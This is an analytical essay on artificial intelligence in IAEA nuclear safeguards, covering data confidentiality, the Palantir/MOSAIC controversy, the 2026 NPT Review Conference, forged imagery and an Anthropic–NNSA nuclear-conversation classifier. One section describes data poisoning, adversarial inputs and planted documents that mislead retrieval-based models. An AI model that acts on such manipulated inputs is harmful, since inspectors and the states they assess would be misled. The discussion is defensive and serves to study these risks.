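Much of the agency's development work depends on support programmes that members run and pay for. In January 2026 there were 24, run by 23 governments and the European Commission, so only about one in eight of the states with safeguards agreements had one. The group extends beyond the West to China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, but South Africa is its only African state, the United Arab Emirates is its only Arab state, and Iran has no programme. All five nuclear-weapon states have programmes, although they choose how much of their own industry to offer for safeguards. A state without nuclear weapons could fairly say that governments exempt from full inspection are helping to build the tools used to inspect everyone else.

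Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom helped to pay for the AI workshop, and Germany and Russia provided staff. US national laboratories and the European Commission did most of the published work on reviewing camera footage.

The agency's dependence on outside help will probably grow, because it lists AI tools and staff training in AI among the 17 capabilities for which it most needs that help. It is looking for new kinds of donor and is considering a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from companies. A company that donates software may also sell to the operators under inspection, or to a government in dispute with the state under evaluation.

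A supplier can cause unequal treatment without intending to. Suppose it trains a model to recognise suspicious buildings, mostly on images from Europe, and the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless sites there but 5% in another region. If one state in each region has 200 harmless sites, the first would get about 2 false alerts and the second about 10. The agency would be running the same program on both, but its analysts would spend five times as long looking into harmless sites in the second state. An overall false alarm rate of 3% would hide this difference. To find it, the agency has to test the model separately for each region, on examples the supplier may not have.

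### Confidential data as training material

The best training data for safeguards models are the footage, accounts and sample results that the agency already holds. States provided this material so that the agency could verify their own declarations. Safeguards agreements long predate modern machine learning and do not settle whether the agency may use the data to train models that it applies to other countries.

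Some models, especially large language models, can reproduce parts of their training data, so a model trained on one state's declarations could in principle reveal something about them to a person working on another state. Withdrawing data is also hard, because deleting a file does not remove its influence from a trained model, which generally has to be trained again without it. *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2025) lists several open questions, including how to protect training data and model outputs, and how to retire an old system without exposing members' information.

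Some designs avoid much of the problem. The Joint Research Centre's tool for camera review trains a small classifier for each camera, so it doesn't need to mix footage from different plants. Retrieval keeps documents in a library outside the language model, where the agency can restrict access to them and delete them. The drawback is that such systems learn less from one state's data that they can apply to another's.

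The agency also has secrets to protect from states. It had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained its confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). The IAEA's report did not discuss how Iran got them. SGLake could make such leaks easier to prevent and trace, because one platform can apply the same access rules to everything and record who opened what. However, using one platform would also make a successful break-in more damaging.

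### Whether a state may inspect the model

A state that can refuse a particular inspector might expect a similar say over a model. The state could ask to see how the developers trained the model and to run the model on its own examples. The agency has a strong reason to refuse, because a government that meant to break the rules could use such access to learn what the model misses.

How much a state needs to see a model depends on what the model contributes. If a classifier picks out an image of a cask leaving a pond, the state can contest the finding without the classifier by looking at the image and explaining the movement. The same is true of a paper that a ranking model flagged for an analyst. But an alarm from a neural network that monitors a plant's sensors has no image or document behind it, so a state that was refused access to the model would have no real chance to reply.

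The agency could use such alarms only to prompt sampling. It could also publish each model's purpose, the kind of data it uses, and its rates of missed events and false alarms, without releasing the model itself. Alvira also asks who is legally and ethically responsible for an error. As long as people draw the conclusions, the agency remains responsible and could not excuse a wrong accusation by blaming the software.

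### Searching beyond declarations

Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to "take full account of technological developments", and the workshop summary cites this as the basis for the agency's interest in AI. The agency has also long held that it must check that declarations are complete as well as correct, because comprehensive agreements cover all nuclear material in peaceful use.

States without an Additional Protocol accepted fewer obligations than states with one, and many governments are careful to preserve that difference. According to *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the first draft of the conference's outcome document described a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together as the "enhanced verification standard" for states that have both. Later drafts dropped the phrase, and the final one called a protocol the "voluntary, sovereign decision"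 of each state. A government that declined the protocol could argue that, by using software to analyze satellite images, trade records and publications, the agency now obtains some of the information that the government chose not to provide.

The agency's best reply is that these sources are open to anyone, and that it may read a published paper whatever treaties the author's country has signed. Software also gives it no new right to enter a building or demand a declaration. This reply is convincing for scientific papers and satellite images. It is weaker for information supplied by another government's intelligence service, and for social media and personal records, because people did not post about their lives to help with a nuclear inspection. Software can also screen every institute in a country, whereas analysts who had to read everything themselves could look closely at only a few.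 States that accepted the earlier scrutiny may not feel that they agreed to this broader screening.

### Palantir and the MOSAIC claims

In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Several writers then claimed that software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company that works for armed forces and intelligence agencies, had shaped the IAEA's findings.

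MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology) was an IAEA project, completed in 2018, to rebuild the safeguards department's ageing software. Palantir's involvement was public well before the war. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the company had a central role in the agency's work on Iran, according to ScheerPost's *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran* (2025). At about that time, Yukiya Amano, then director general, said the agency was collecting more than a million pieces of open-source information a month.

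Claims made in 2025 went much further. Klarenberg (2025), in *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon*, described MOSAIC itself as a Palantir creation that had been central to safeguards for a decade. A commentary published by the Ron Paul Institute, an American think tank, described it as an AI system that predicts nuclear threats from satellite images, social media and personnel logs, and claimed that its data had "shaped" the agency's report on Iran of 31 May 2025. The commentary relied on another online commentator for its description of the system and misdated the Board's resolution of 12 June to 6 June.

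According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of his remarks to the press at the United Nations, Grossi responded in October 2025 that the agency does not use Mosaic in place of inspections to monitor Iran or any other country. He said that AI tools sort information and inspectors draw the conclusions. His remarks leave open whether Palantir's software helped sort the material that the agency's Iran evaluators read.

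The origins of the May report count against the stronger claim, that software steered the agency towards accusing Iran of an imminent bomb. The Board had asked for the report in November 2024, and it covered a years-long investigation of four places where Iran had undeclared nuclear material or activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025). Inspectors had found uranium particles at some of these places years earlier, and that evidence did not come from a data-analysis program. Grossi told the Board that Iran had repeatedly failed to answer the agency's questions or to give credible explanations. The association also points out that the report found no evidence of a current secret programme, which does not fit that claim well.

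Palantir is documented to have supplied software to the agency, but nobody has produced evidence that the software determined a finding. The software's exact role in evaluating Iran remains unknown. The agency could answer most such suspicions in advance by publishing a list of the tools it uses in evaluations, with the supplier and purpose of each.

Some of the suspicion comes from the possible consequences of a non-compliance finding. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* stresses that such a finding does not confirm that a state has a secret weapons programme, but Israel reportedly timed its attack on Iran to follow the resolution and used it as a justification. The same commentary argues that a state should respond to a finding by resolving the underlying issues, because attacking the agency's credibility only increases suspicion. That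 advice is harder for Iran to accept because the war began a day after the finding.

### Joint development, shared benchmarks and certified models

One way to reduce distrust is to let states that may face inspection help build the tools. Their experts could choose training examples, label them and take part in the tests. The IAEA and Euratom develop review software together, but they were already partners when they started. Joint work is much harder between rivals, who have never agreed on how to build an information barrier for checking warheads.

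Shared benchmarks would require less of the participants. States would agree on one set of test images or documents, and anyone could score a model on it. A state that distrusted the supplier could then check the reported error rates itself. However, developers can tune a model to a public test, and a public test also reveals the kinds of cases the agency looks for. The agency could publish part of the set and keep the rest secret. A model that did much better on the public part would have been tuned to it. The 2025 workshop recommended benchmarks for satellite images, but only for the agency's internal use.

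Certification would also guarantee that the agency uses the model that passed the test. An independent body would test one version, and the agency would record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. This works for a model that stays the same for years, but inspectors keep training new classifiers in the camera tool, so a certifier would have to approve that tool's training procedure instead. States would also have to agree on a certifier, which could reopen the dispute about suppliers.

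### AI at the 2026 Review Conference

NPT members review the treaty at a conference every five years and normally try to agree on a final document by consensus. Before the 2026 conference, Alvira argued that AI in safeguards would be a good subject for limited cooperation there, because it is technical and every member should want efficient inspections. Alvira cites research showing that rival countries often cooperate on AI, and recommends an independent group of experts that would report its findings to all states, perhaps hosted by the UN's disarmament research institute. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states that promotes disarmament, had already submitted a paper on the risks and benefits of new technologies.

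Alvira discusses several good reasons for doubt. Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warned that official talks on AI and nuclear weapons could damage consensus on reducing nuclear risks. Many states without nuclear weapons are reluctant to strengthen inspections while the nuclear powers make so little progress on disarmament. Alvira also concedes that detailed questions about confidential data or legal responsibility may be too technical for the conference, and could cast doubt on tools the agency is still exploring.

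The 2026 Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, and its debate about AI concerned weapons, not safeguards. An early draft called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. On 21 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, replaced this with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies (Elbahtimy, *One Day To Go*, 2026). InDepthNews (2026) reported that only Russia had opposed the wording on AI in nuclear command systems. The general reference stayed in the last draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The draft paragraphs on the IAEA asked states to give the agency political, technical and financial support, and did not mention AI.

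Even the general reference was not adopted, because Viet never put the document to a decision. The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association's journal that the United States had insisted on the sentence and Iran had refused it (Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026)). It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

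The failure shows how easily a dispute about one country can block everything else in a forum that works by consensus. It does not prove that technical cooperation on AI in safeguards is impossible, since the drafts never proposed any. The next conference is in 2031, and preparatory meetings normally take place in the three years before it. Until then, the IAEA and the members that support its programmes will settle most of these questions in practice by choosing which tools to build and which data to train them on.

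## Manipulated data and dual-use risks

Software that works as designed still gives a wrong result if someone has falsified its data. The knowledge behind it can also help military planners or a state that wants to produce nuclear material in secret.

### Fabricated images and documents

During the war with Iran in 2026, the *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted two satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. The post had more than 950,000 views. According to *Fact check* (2026) by the German broadcaster DW, the site was a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth picture from February 2025, down to the position of every vehicle. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, by the Australian news agency AAP, reported that Google's detection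 tool also found a hidden watermark that Google's image generators add.

Iran had attacked the base, and genuine satellite images showed the damage, so an analyst who checked only whether the attack had happened would have accepted a fabricated image of it.

After the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, AI-generated videos of the strikes spread on social media, Tariq (2025) reported for AAP in *US strikes on Iran spark fresh wave of disinformation*. A fake picture of a human chain around the Bushehr nuclear power plant put the chimney closer to the sea than the dome, but satellite images show that the dome is closer, according to Full Fact's *Fake picture of human chain around Iranian power plant circulates online*.

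In May 2025, shortly after fighting between India and Pakistan, a bulletin that appeared to come from Pakistan's climate ministry announced a radiation leak. The ministry told Geo, a Pakistani broadcaster, that the document was fake. Geo Fact Check's *Fact-check* lists errors in it, including misspelled words and an accident at "24:55" hours. Soch Fact Check, another Pakistani group, found that the division named on the bulletin as its issuer does not exist. The IAEA said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation, according to PTI's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025). Nobody has shown that the forger used AI.

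The IAEA has dealt with forged documents before. In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that papers describing Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. Agency staff had compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government.

Fakes have become easier to make. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reported that *The New York Times* had counted more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks of the 2026 war. Most of the exposed fakes were aimed at the public and carelessly made. A government that wanted to mislead inspectors would presumably take more care. Parada and colleagues warn that a state could forge satellite images to implicate another state or to hide its own activities. They also cite an older case in which a Swedish agency had trees and fields drawn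 over a government headquarters on aerial photographs.

Detection software offers limited protection against fake images. One program rated a fake image of burning oil fields as AI-generated with 73% confidence, and DW advises caution because such programs also flag genuine pictures. If the IAEA ran a detector with a 1% false alarm rate on the satellite images it buys, it would flag about ten genuine images in every thousand and probably no forgeries, since the agency orders these images from the companies that took them. A watermark is better evidence that an image is AI-generated, but a missing watermark proves little because a forger can use a generator that does not add one.

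### Tampering with training data and inputs

Forged images can mislead people, but someone could also tamper with the model. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples a model learns from so that it learns something false. An adversarial input has been changed to make a trained model misread it, often in a way a person would not notice. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2026) lists both among the new risks that AI brings to nuclear plants. The report draws on a workshop of 20 technical experts in Vienna in October 2025.

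Poisoning is the harder of the two to detect and correct, because the fault stays in the model and affects every later result until developers retrain it on clean data.

The risk of manipulated data depends on the source. Few people handle footage from an inspectorate's own cameras, but a program that collects news and papers from the web will also collect material written to mislead. Retrieval, in which a language model answers from stored documents, reduces invented answers but does not solve this problem, because the model would summarise a planted document accurately and cite it. An analyst would still have to check who wrote the document and whether independent evidence supports it.

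Because AI agents carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, they could do more damage if someone manipulated them. Participants in the IAEA's 2025 workshop said agents need strong protection against unauthorised access, data manipulation and unintended behaviour.

### Signed images, several suppliers and isolated networks

An inspectorate can avoid much of the work of spotting fakes by keeping proof of where its data came from. Surveillance cameras do this with a digital signature:

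1. The camera calculates a short code from each image. Changing a single pixel would produce a different code.
2. It combines this code with a secret key, stored inside its sealed housing, to produce the signature.
3. The reviewer's software recalculates the code from the image it received and checks it against the signature with a second, public key.

The public key can check signatures but cannot create them. The inspectorate can therefore give it to the state, and both can confirm that an image is unaltered without either being able to forge one. This matters between rivals because, with one shared key, anyone able to check an image could also fake one. Numbering and dating the images also reveals any that are missing.

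A signature proves that an image is what the camera recorded, but not that the camera was working properly or pointed at the right place, so inspectors still have to examine the equipment and its seals. Signatures are less useful for plant sensors that belong to the operator, because a signature added by the operator's computer shows only that the operator sent the reading. The inspectorate therefore needs its own authenticated connection close to the sensor.

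The best protection against forged satellite images is to compare images from several suppliers. A forger would have to produce matching images from different satellites, taken at different angles and times of day, and make them agree with the free European images. But suppliers are not independent if they answer to the same government. After the American request of April 2026, Planet Labs released new images of the war zone only case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor, another American company, said that the government had not contacted it, but it was already limiting who could buy images of parts of the Middle East, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

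Planet had restored access to images of nearly 800 places in Iran by early July, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site citing the BBC. In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report of new American pressure on the companies. Restrictions also help forgers, because the fact-checkers needed genuine pictures of the same places to expose the fakes.

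Running models on isolated networks makes remote tampering much harder and keeps confidential data in. The IAEA already runs its staff chatbot offline and controls the servers that search Canadian reactor footage. However, new images and software updates must still be brought in, and each transfer could introduce errors or allow sabotage. Case Lackner and Zarka also point out that ordinary consumer devices increasingly contain network connections, sometimes without a label, so someone may bring one into a protected building without realising it can connect. They advise nuclear plants to plan for quick recovery, because preventing every attack is unrealistic. For an inspectorate, that would mean keeping signed original data and earlier versions of each model, so that staff could repeat an analysis after discovering a fault.

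In April 2025 the IAEA approved a research project on these problems, described in its *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025). The project will look for weaknesses in AI systems at nuclear facilities and develop protections and controls, along with tools and training for security staff. The risks listed include data manipulation, opaque algorithms and compromised training data. Research organisations in all member states could apply until 30 November 2025, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*.

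The project covers operators' systems rather than the safeguards department's own models. It could still help inspectors, because any monitoring based on plant data depends on how well the operator protects those data. Projects like this usually take several years, so plants and inspectorates will probably choose many of their tools before the results are available.

### AI in nuclear material production

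The workshop summary also states, without giving an example, that AI "may be used in nuclear material production", including enrichment and reprocessing, and that preventing misuse requires policymakers and industry to work together. The topics at the IAEA's November 2026 safeguards symposium included rules for technologies that "could undermine safeguards", with AI and additive manufacturing (3D printing) as the examples.

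These are statements of concern, and neither document describes a state that has used AI in this way. The concern is plausible because methods that make an ordinary chemical plant more efficient also work for plutonium production. AI-assisted research could also shorten the time a state needs to master a process. If it did, some routes to weapon material that the IAEA's evaluators now class as long term would deserve earlier attention. The agency could revise its estimates without proof that anyone had misused AI.

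Even if AI made the design work easier, a secret plant would still need uranium, buildings and equipment. Trade records, satellite images and environmental samples would therefore remain useful.

### Locating sites and choosing targets

Software that helps inspectors find nuclear plants can also help an air force find them. The University of Missouri project that searched for air-defence missile sites shows how close the two uses are.

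The official reason for restricting images of the Middle East is the fear that they will be used for targeting. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Planet told customers it wanted to prevent adversaries from using its images against allied forces and civilians. In December 2026, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported that American officials and members of Congress feared Iran would use commercial images to target US bases. The headline of Abdel-Ghani's article gives another motive, which is to hide the effect of American strikes. Both motives may be real. The restrictions may also achieve less than intended, since SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) points to a Russian supply of images that Washington does not control.

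Recognition software adds almost nothing to what an attacker already knows about a power reactor whose location is public. The risk is greater for objects that move or that a state has not disclosed. Under the satellite scheme that Morić and Korda proposed for arms control, each side would expose its mobile launchers to the other's satellites. Each side relies on the other not knowing where its launchers are, and might refuse to take part if the images or the counting software could guide an attack.

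Delaying the release of images would reduce the risk that they are used for targeting, and would do little harm to verification. An image of a new building is nearly as useful to a safeguards analyst after two weeks, while a two-week-old position of a lorry is useless for targeting. The delay works less well for fixed sites that a state has not announced. A government whose plants have been bombed may hesitate to tell anyone where a new one is, including the inspectors who are entitled to know.

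### A classifier for nuclear questions to a chatbot

Chatbots raise a similar problem, because they answer students, engineers and people trying to build a bomb. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude chatbot, built a classifier to spot dangerous nuclear conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its release in August 2025.

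NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models for dangerous answers in a secure environment. They then listed warning signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It could not test the classifier on real users' conversations without exposing private data, so it generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic adjusted the system, and they repeated the cycle.

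In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. All the errors were therefore missed harmful prompts, and the three figures together reveal what was in the test:

share of harmful prompts = (100 − 96.2) ÷ (100 − 94.8) ≈ 73%

Only about 80 of 300 prompts would then have been harmless. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 4%, at the 95% confidence level. In real use, almost every conversation is harmless. If one in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about one alert in a hundred would be real.

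The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was running. This is a useful check, but the testers' prompts were deliberately alarming, and a cautious user's might not be. Anthropic has given no detection rate for real traffic, and nobody knows how many harmful conversations the system missed there.

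Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the project "security theater". She argues that a model is limited by its training data, so a classifier has nothing to protect if Claude was not trained on nuclear secrets. This objection is strong for classified designs but weaker for models that can combine scattered public facts into something more useful than any one of them. Models have become better at this since 2025.

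The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, partly supports each side. Experts at its workshops worried that AI could help people piece together weaknesses in the protection of nuclear sites from public information. But they thought a would-be bomb maker's main obstacle was getting nuclear material, not knowledge. The Forum therefore suggests that better protection of plants and material may matter more than limiting what models can do. That conclusion suits AI companies, though the physical obstacle is real. The Vienna centre VCDNP, which ran the workshops with the Forum, also concluded that most of the burden would fall on those who protect nuclear sites, and called for regular contact between them and AI developers.

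### Openness and secrecy

The Forum also notes that the civilian nuclear industry has long published a great deal about its operations, which was less risky when people had to request documents and combine them by hand. The same change affects safeguards research, where papers on detectors routinely describe what the detectors miss, and software can now collect these descriptions from hundreds of papers.

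Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faults that developers overlook or prefer not to mention. Some loss detectors have near-perfect scores, and much of the reason to doubt those scores comes from published experiments in which similar models failed on unfamiliar losses. If those experiments had been secret, an inspectorate might have bought a poor tool and a state would have had no grounds to question it.

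Cryptographers usually design systems to stay secure even if an opponent knows everything except the key. Cameras that digitally sign their images work this way, so their makers can publish the design and let anyone look for flaws. A classifier has no key, and its blind spots are a fixed part of it, so publishing them in detail could help someone exploit them.

An inspectorate can use random selection as something like a secret key. If staff review a random sample of the footage that the software discarded, they can announce the sampling rule and rate, because nobody can predict which images they will choose. The same applies to short-notice inspections. An inspectorate that relies on such checks can be more open about its software than one that relies on the software alone.

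A reasonable policy would be to publish each tool's purpose, test design, sample sizes and error rates, and to withhold confidential footage, alert thresholds and specific examples of what the tool misses. The chatbot classifier suggests that this is workable. Anthropic and the NNSA kept the warning signs private, but the percentages they published were enough to show that the test provides little evidence about false alarms. But only people with access to nuclear secrets could judge whether the warning signs are the right ones. A government can appoint such reviewers for a national programme, while the member states of an international inspectorate would first have to agree on whom to trust with that information.
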